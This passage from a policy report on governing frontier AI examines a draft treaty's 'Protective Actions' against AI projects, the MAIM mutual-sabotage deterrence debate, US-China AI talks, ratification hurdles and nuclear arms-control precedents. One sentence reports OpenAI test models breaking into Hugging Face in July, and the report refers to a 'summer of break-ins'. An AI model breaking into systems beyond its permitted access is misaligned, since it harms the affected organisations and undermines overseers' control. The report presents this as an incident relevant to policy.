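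If the council found a breach, it could require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include cyberattacks on AI projects, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. Members could use them against any country, including one that had left or never joined, if there was credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence or was about to.

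The draft sets several limits:

- The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.
- The attacker must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop.
- It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it cannot use the action to take territory or change a government.
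- Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. The council reviews it afterwards and can penalise misuse.

Scher and colleagues argue that similar agreements leave such threats unspoken, and that stating them makes deterrence clearer and abuse harder. They cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and the June 2025 air strikes on Iran.

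The United States and China could each veto a finding that it had broken the treaty, so the formal penalties would reach everyone except the two countries that matter most. But a member does not need the council's permission for a Protective Action. Against either country, the treaty would therefore offer few options between a complaint and an attack, apart from sanctions that others imposed on their own. If the attacker was the United States or China, it could also veto a finding that its attack was unjustified. Under the earlier version from If Anyone Builds It, a majority of the 15-member council could find either country in breach, which would at least give its rival a step to take before using force.

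The promise not to retaliate would be hard to keep. A country that believed itself innocent would be unlikely to accept a missile strike, even if a treaty described the strike as protective. The draft also bases these actions on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". Lawyers have long disagreed about whether that right permits a first strike, and a training run is very different from an armed attack.

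Scher and colleagues mention other penalties that would take effect almost at once and would not require an air strike, but leave them out of the draft. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's large chip clusters, or require several governments to keep renewing each chip's licence. They could also put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. For these penalties to work, each power would have to give its rival leverage over its economy in advance.

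### Sabotage without a treaty

Governments could threaten sabotage without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence would disrupt the project, first with covert interference and cyberattacks, then with physical attacks on data centres if those failed. Each side would expect this, so neither would make a bid for dominance. Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack, the sabotage would happen before the rival finished its project.

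*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers mutual sabotage of AI projects a possible default outcome and cites Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme as a precedent. This arrangement would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these figures imply about a 25% chance that China attacks and the United States backs down, and a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not, which could lead to war. They are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that an attack could fail to make the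 United States back down nearly as often as it succeeds.

One objection is that a government would lose too little by defying the threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND point out that a government loses its project whether it gives in or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Since there is almost no penalty beyond the wasted money, the deterrence condition would be met only if the chance of stopping the project were close to 100%. MIRI doubts that sabotage could achieve this. Developers can return to an earlier copy of a model, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both sides but never stopped them. To deter a government that wanted superintelligence badly enough, the saboteur might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater risk of war.

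In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that sabotage is useful even if it only causes delay. The target must spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and small attacks warn it that larger ones may follow. If it continues anyway, other governments learn how dangerous its intentions are. This is a fair argument for using sabotage to gain time, but that is a weaker claim than saying the threat of sabotage would prevent the race.

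Critics also worry about misjudgement. Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an obvious line to cross, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual and mostly out of sight. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the proposal suggests. Hendrycks and his co-authors would draw the line at AI systems that do AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI objects that a developer could approach that line in steps too small to justify an attack, and that the final stage might be too quick for anyone to respond.

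Attacking innocent governments by mistake would weaken deterrence as well as risk war. If a cheating government faces a 40% chance of attack and an innocent one faces 10%, cheating adds only 30 percentage points to the risk. To deter cheating, the harm from an attack must then be more than 3.3 times the gain from cheating, compared with 2.5 times if innocent governments were never attacked.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years to respond, and that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. They also argue that the danger of war comes from the race itself, since frightened governments would consider attacking whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum,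 2025) also counts preventive war among the risks of a race. But Hendrycks and Khoja's argument depends on attacks being likely anyway. Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance of an effective Chinese campaign, and encouraging governments to prepare for one could raise that chance.

The treaty sets its thresholds earlier, at the number of chips in a building and the size of a training run, which outsiders can measure more easily than a laboratory's progress towards automated research. MIRI recommends tying the threat of sabotage to similar thresholds. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the more stable forms of MAIM would include verification, and expect the threat of sabotage to push rivals towards it. MIRI notes that this is circular, because governments would need inspections to know when sabotage was justified, and would have to threaten sabotage to get the inspections.

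Other researchers would rather make AI projects hard to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose strengthening the American AI industry so that it could withstand a conflict, which would give rivals less reason to start one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. MAIM, by contrast, depends on AI projects being easy to attack. Delaney suggests that its supporters should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and security loose enough for rivals to see inside. Looser security would also make it easier for criminals to steal the models, and the EU's law requires developers to prevent such theft.

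## Would the United States and China accept binding rules?

A treaty cannot bind the United States or China without its government's consent. By early December 2026 neither had accepted a legal limit on training frontier models. They had promised to keep talking and to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and the US also reports an understanding on military decisions.

### What governments have agreed so far

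The first legally binding AI treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but the United States has not ratified it and China has not signed. It takes effect only after five signatories ratify it, at least three of them Council of Europe members.

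The convention would have little effect on frontier training. It excludes national defence, lets governments exempt national security, and mostly leaves out research and development before a system is in use. Each government can also choose whether to apply the duties directly to companies or deal with them in some other way. Members report to one another on what they have done but face no penalty for doing too little.

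The United Nations has two AI bodies, and neither can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence on civilian AI. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every country a chance to speak. It first met in Geneva in July, where the panel called for guardrails in a preliminary report, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026).

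UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants more than this. On 23 November, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that the framework meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term. The summit's declaration mainly asks for investment in poorer countries' AI capacity.

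Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and six countries signed the voluntary Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. AI companies also reached an agreement with President Trump in September, but such an agreement is not a law and does not bind Chinese developers.

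### Two summits and an incident channel

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, and no second round followed. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides kept chip export controls out of those talks, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

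Trump and Xi Jinping approved the idea at their Washington summit a few days later. They agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a regular dialogue about risks and benefits. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

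Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents either side would have to report. By mid-November, the governments had also not said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). If the OpenAI test models that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Washington would have had to decide whether the incident counted as serious and how soon to call, and Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe it was an accident.

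The next round of the dialogue was due in November, and it is unclear whether it took place. Bessent said in September that senior officials would discuss AI risks again in Shenzhen (ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026)), so the governments may count their talks there as that round. But they had announced no date for it by 17 November, and Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, still described the dialogue as scheduled for November.

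The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November did produce an understanding on military AI. Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes further than a November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how it would work. China's foreign ministry recorded Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The understanding would also be very hard to verify, because an army could remove the human with a software update. And because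 it covers military use, it would not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

A quarrel over tariffs could easily interrupt the talks on AI between the United States and China. China's commerce ministry says that the September talks took place within the two countries' trade negotiations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). The leaders extended their tariff truce by only two months that week, and its future may depend on their next meeting, planned for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

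### What each government wants

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. Reports differ on whether he then said that the United States opposed "robust" or "globalist" regulation of it. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, has "robust", and Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist".

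A president who opposes "robust" regulation would reject strong rules of any kind, while one who opposes "globalist" regulation might still accept a deal he had negotiated with Xi himself. "Globalist" fits his administration's record better. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies. But Trump also said in Shenzhen that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, which rules out a halt under either reading.

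Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead over China, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent considers that lead the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that sees its lead as a safety measure will regard limits on its own developers as dangerous.

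Xi sounds much keener on rules. He urged safeguards at the White House in September (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)), two months after calling for shared rules and technical standards in Shanghai. His government wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, supplemented by talks with Washington (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). China has many supporters in the General Assembly, where few countries favor American export controls.

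China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. The legal scholar Jianyun Huang sketches one possible design in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Governments would first sign a general convention and add binding protocols as they came to agree. The organisation would monitor compliance with civilian safety standards and run a technology transfer fund and a shared pool of computing power. These are Huang's ideas, not the Chinese government's, but the fund and the computing pool show how far apart the two countries could be, since American export controls exist to prevent that kind of sharing.

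China's enthusiasm is weak evidence that it would accept limits. The country that is behind gains most if the leading country slows down, and Xi's speeches have so far not required China to give anything up. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much better evidence, but Xi has not made one in public.

Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested a more practical agenda for November's AI talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two sides would define a serious risk, then agree on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't. Consequences for failing to report would make the channel more than a promise, but neither government has endorsed them.

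A rule on testing models before release may be the easiest place to start. Bessent expects the dialogue to cover such tests, and Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, proposes that it next take up developers' duties before release. China already requires approval before a company launches a public chatbot, so it would only have to change what officials test for. But such a rule would not cover models that a developer keeps for itself, and these may matter most in a race.

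### Getting a treaty through the Senate

An American president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the senators voting approve it, which is 67 if all 100 vote. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but they would still need many Republican votes to approve a treaty, and the Senate cannot ratify one without the president.

The Senate has approved arms treaties with Moscow by large margins, including 93 to 5 for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1988 and 71 to 26 for New START in 2010. It rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999, when only 48 senators voted for it. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 with 74 votes, but a 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples abroad. If an AI treaty had a similar exception, a president could lawfully keep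 inspectors out of the data centre they most wanted to see.

The United States can join an agreement without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Congress approved the first Soviet-American limits on missile launchers in 1972 by a joint resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each house. A president can also make a political deal without Congress, but the next president can drop it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

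The mood in Congress favours tighter controls on China over a bargain with it. Bloomberg reports that allegations of Chinese spying involving a companion of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, have emboldened those who want stricter limits on chips. China's foreign ministry calls the allegations groundless.

Ratification would be simpler in China than in the United States, because the standing committee of China's legislature approves treaties and does not defy the party leadership. But China's commitment would not be more reassuring, since no independent court or opposition party could expose a breach.

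### What the developers want

OpenAI supports a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and coordinate policy on high-risk uses, but none of these functions would allow it to stop a training run. Beijing would also find it hard to accept American leadership, just as Trump would find it hard to accept a body based on the UN.

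Some of OpenAI's competitors have gone further in their public statements. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also said he would prefer a slower pace, but he doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with China. He argued instead for withholding chips from China, which he thought would leave the race mainly between companies like his and Hassabis's. He was confident that those companies could reach some agreement.

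Hassabis's condition is the very problem this report examines, so his support commits Google to nothing until governments have solved it. Amodei's alternative avoids the need for China's consent, but only as long as chip controls hold China back. It would also need the other American developers to agree. Meta is an obvious obstacle because it has refused to sign the EU's code of practice and has set up political groups to fight state AI rules. OpenAI's position is mixed. Its president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that also opposes strict state rules.

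Earlier appeals give little reason to expect developers to slow down on their own. In a 2023 open letter, more than 30,000 people called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it and founded xAI the same year.

### Could Washington trade chips for consent?

The United States is trying to keep China behind in AI with export controls, but any regime that covers Chinese developers needs China's agreement. The American rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen to discuss cooperation on AI.

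Supporters can answer that the controls give Washington something to trade. NATO used missiles this way in 1979, when it decided to deploy new American ones in Europe while offering to negotiate them away. Soviet negotiators walked out when the missiles arrived in 1983, but they later returned, and the INF Treaty removed the missiles on both sides.

The racing game from the first section shows what a similar trade could do for AI. In that game, a country gains 1 point by racing instead of holding back, whatever its rival does. Suppose the United States supplies China with chips worth *c* points for as long as China holds back. If *c* is above 1, China does better by holding back, whatever the United States does. But the offer doesn't change the American payoffs, so the United States still gains a point by racing. If it races while China holds back, it gets 4 points, its best result. China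 would therefore need something to offer or withhold in return. Its rare earths are the most likely candidate, since American officials were still pressing for normal shipments in September.

China may also have little interest in the chips on offer. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China is trying to build its own supply. He thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, more advanced chips would still be a valuable offer, but Washington would be most reluctant to provide those. Their value as a concession will also shrink as Huawei's chips improve.

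Renting chips to Chinese developers would suit a deal better than selling them, because China would keep any chips it had bought if the deal collapsed. The United States could allow more rentals as inspections proceeded, and stop the rentals if the inspections failed. Neither side is discussing such a deal for now, and the chip measures in the defence bill would make one harder to reach by limiting what a president could legally offer.

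### From the Baruch Plan to the missile treaties

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy. Under the plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the UN, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with uranium mines, and search for any carried out in secret. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

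Soviet negotiators instead wanted the bombs destroyed within three months and inspection settled afterwards. They also refused to give up the veto. In December a UN commission approved the plan by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect over Soviet opposition. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might have refused any terms. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

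The United States and the Soviet Union later agreed to limits, but they took 26 years to reach the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement (SALT I) and 41 to reach the INF Treaty.

| | Baruch Plan, 1946 | SALT I, 1972 | INF Treaty, 1987 | A halt on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | American monopoly | Rough parity | Rough parity | China months behind in models, further behind in chips |
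| What the parties would give up | Control of their atomic industries, and later the American bombs | More missile launchers | A whole class of missiles | Larger training runs |
| Main check | An international owner and its inspectors | Satellites | Resident inspectors | Inspectors and devices, many still untested |
| Result | No agreement | Expired in 1977, though both sides kept to it for years | Lasted until 2019 | – |

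Nuclear parity helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to limit their missiles because neither had to accept permanent inferiority. Satellites also helped, since each side could count the other's missile silos without asking permission. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no such check, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its germ weapons programme after signing it.

Frontier AI today resembles atomic weapons in 1946 in some ways. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let members keep running their existing models. The United States has better models, and China has only about 9% of the world's computing power, so a Chinese negotiator might think the treaty would freeze the American advantage. Much of the technology for checking training runs is also unfinished. But the United States has no monopoly on frontier AI, and giving up a lead of a few months would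 be a much smaller concession than giving up the world's only atomic bombs.

The later record also suggests that modest steps can lead to binding rules, though perhaps only after a serious crisis. The Cuban missile crisis brought Washington and Moscow close to war in October 1962. They set up their hotline the following June and signed a treaty against most nuclear tests less than two months later. AI has had a summer of break-ins but no crisis on that scale, and the United States and China have not yet agreed on rules for when to use the new incident channel.

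### The case against global rules

Some opponents would reject binding global rules even if both governments could be persuaded. Their most direct argument is that a halt that prevents a disaster could also delay cures for diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If more advanced AI would prevent 5% of those deaths, a halt that delayed it by ten years would lead to 30 million more deaths, equal to about 0.4% of the people now alive. Counting only people now alive, the halt would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.4 percentage points. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, the halt would have to lower that chance by almost 4 points.

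Nobody knows either number, so people who agree on the arithmetic still disagree about the policy. Supporters of a halt can add that existing models would still help medical research, and that preventing extinction would be worth far more if future generations were counted. The objection to a halt is much weaker against plans like Belfield's, which would let frontier development continue under supervision.

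A more specific worry is surveillance. A register of chips in large data centres would intrude on few people, but under the research limits in Scher and colleagues' treaty, monitors would interview scientists and control what they work on. American law might not allow such limits. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech, and the Supreme Court has held that a treaty cannot override the Constitution. Governments could reply that they already restrict research on nuclear weapons. Still, there is a good case for relying on chip controls as far as possible, though they would become ineffective sooner if research continued freely.

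The last argument is that binding global rules would concentrate power. A country that regulates badly can see others do better, and people can move elsewhere, but a mistaken global rule would apply everywhere. An agency strong enough to stop any developer might also serve whichever government came to dominate it. Countries other than the United States and China have particular reason to worry. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

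Guterres starts from the same concern but argues nearly the opposite. He told the Security Council that a handful of countries and companies already hold too much power over AI, and that most states have had little say. Without common rules, those states would have even less influence over a developer in California or Beijing. A treaty might help a country like Barbados if the treaty's council had elected members, but it would not do much if the council had only two members, each with a veto.

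An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members agreed in 1995, without a vote, to extend it indefinitely. An AI treaty could run for five years and lapse unless its members renewed it. The time limit should make the treaty easier to sign, but a government that expected it to lapse would have a reason to stockpile chips in preparation.
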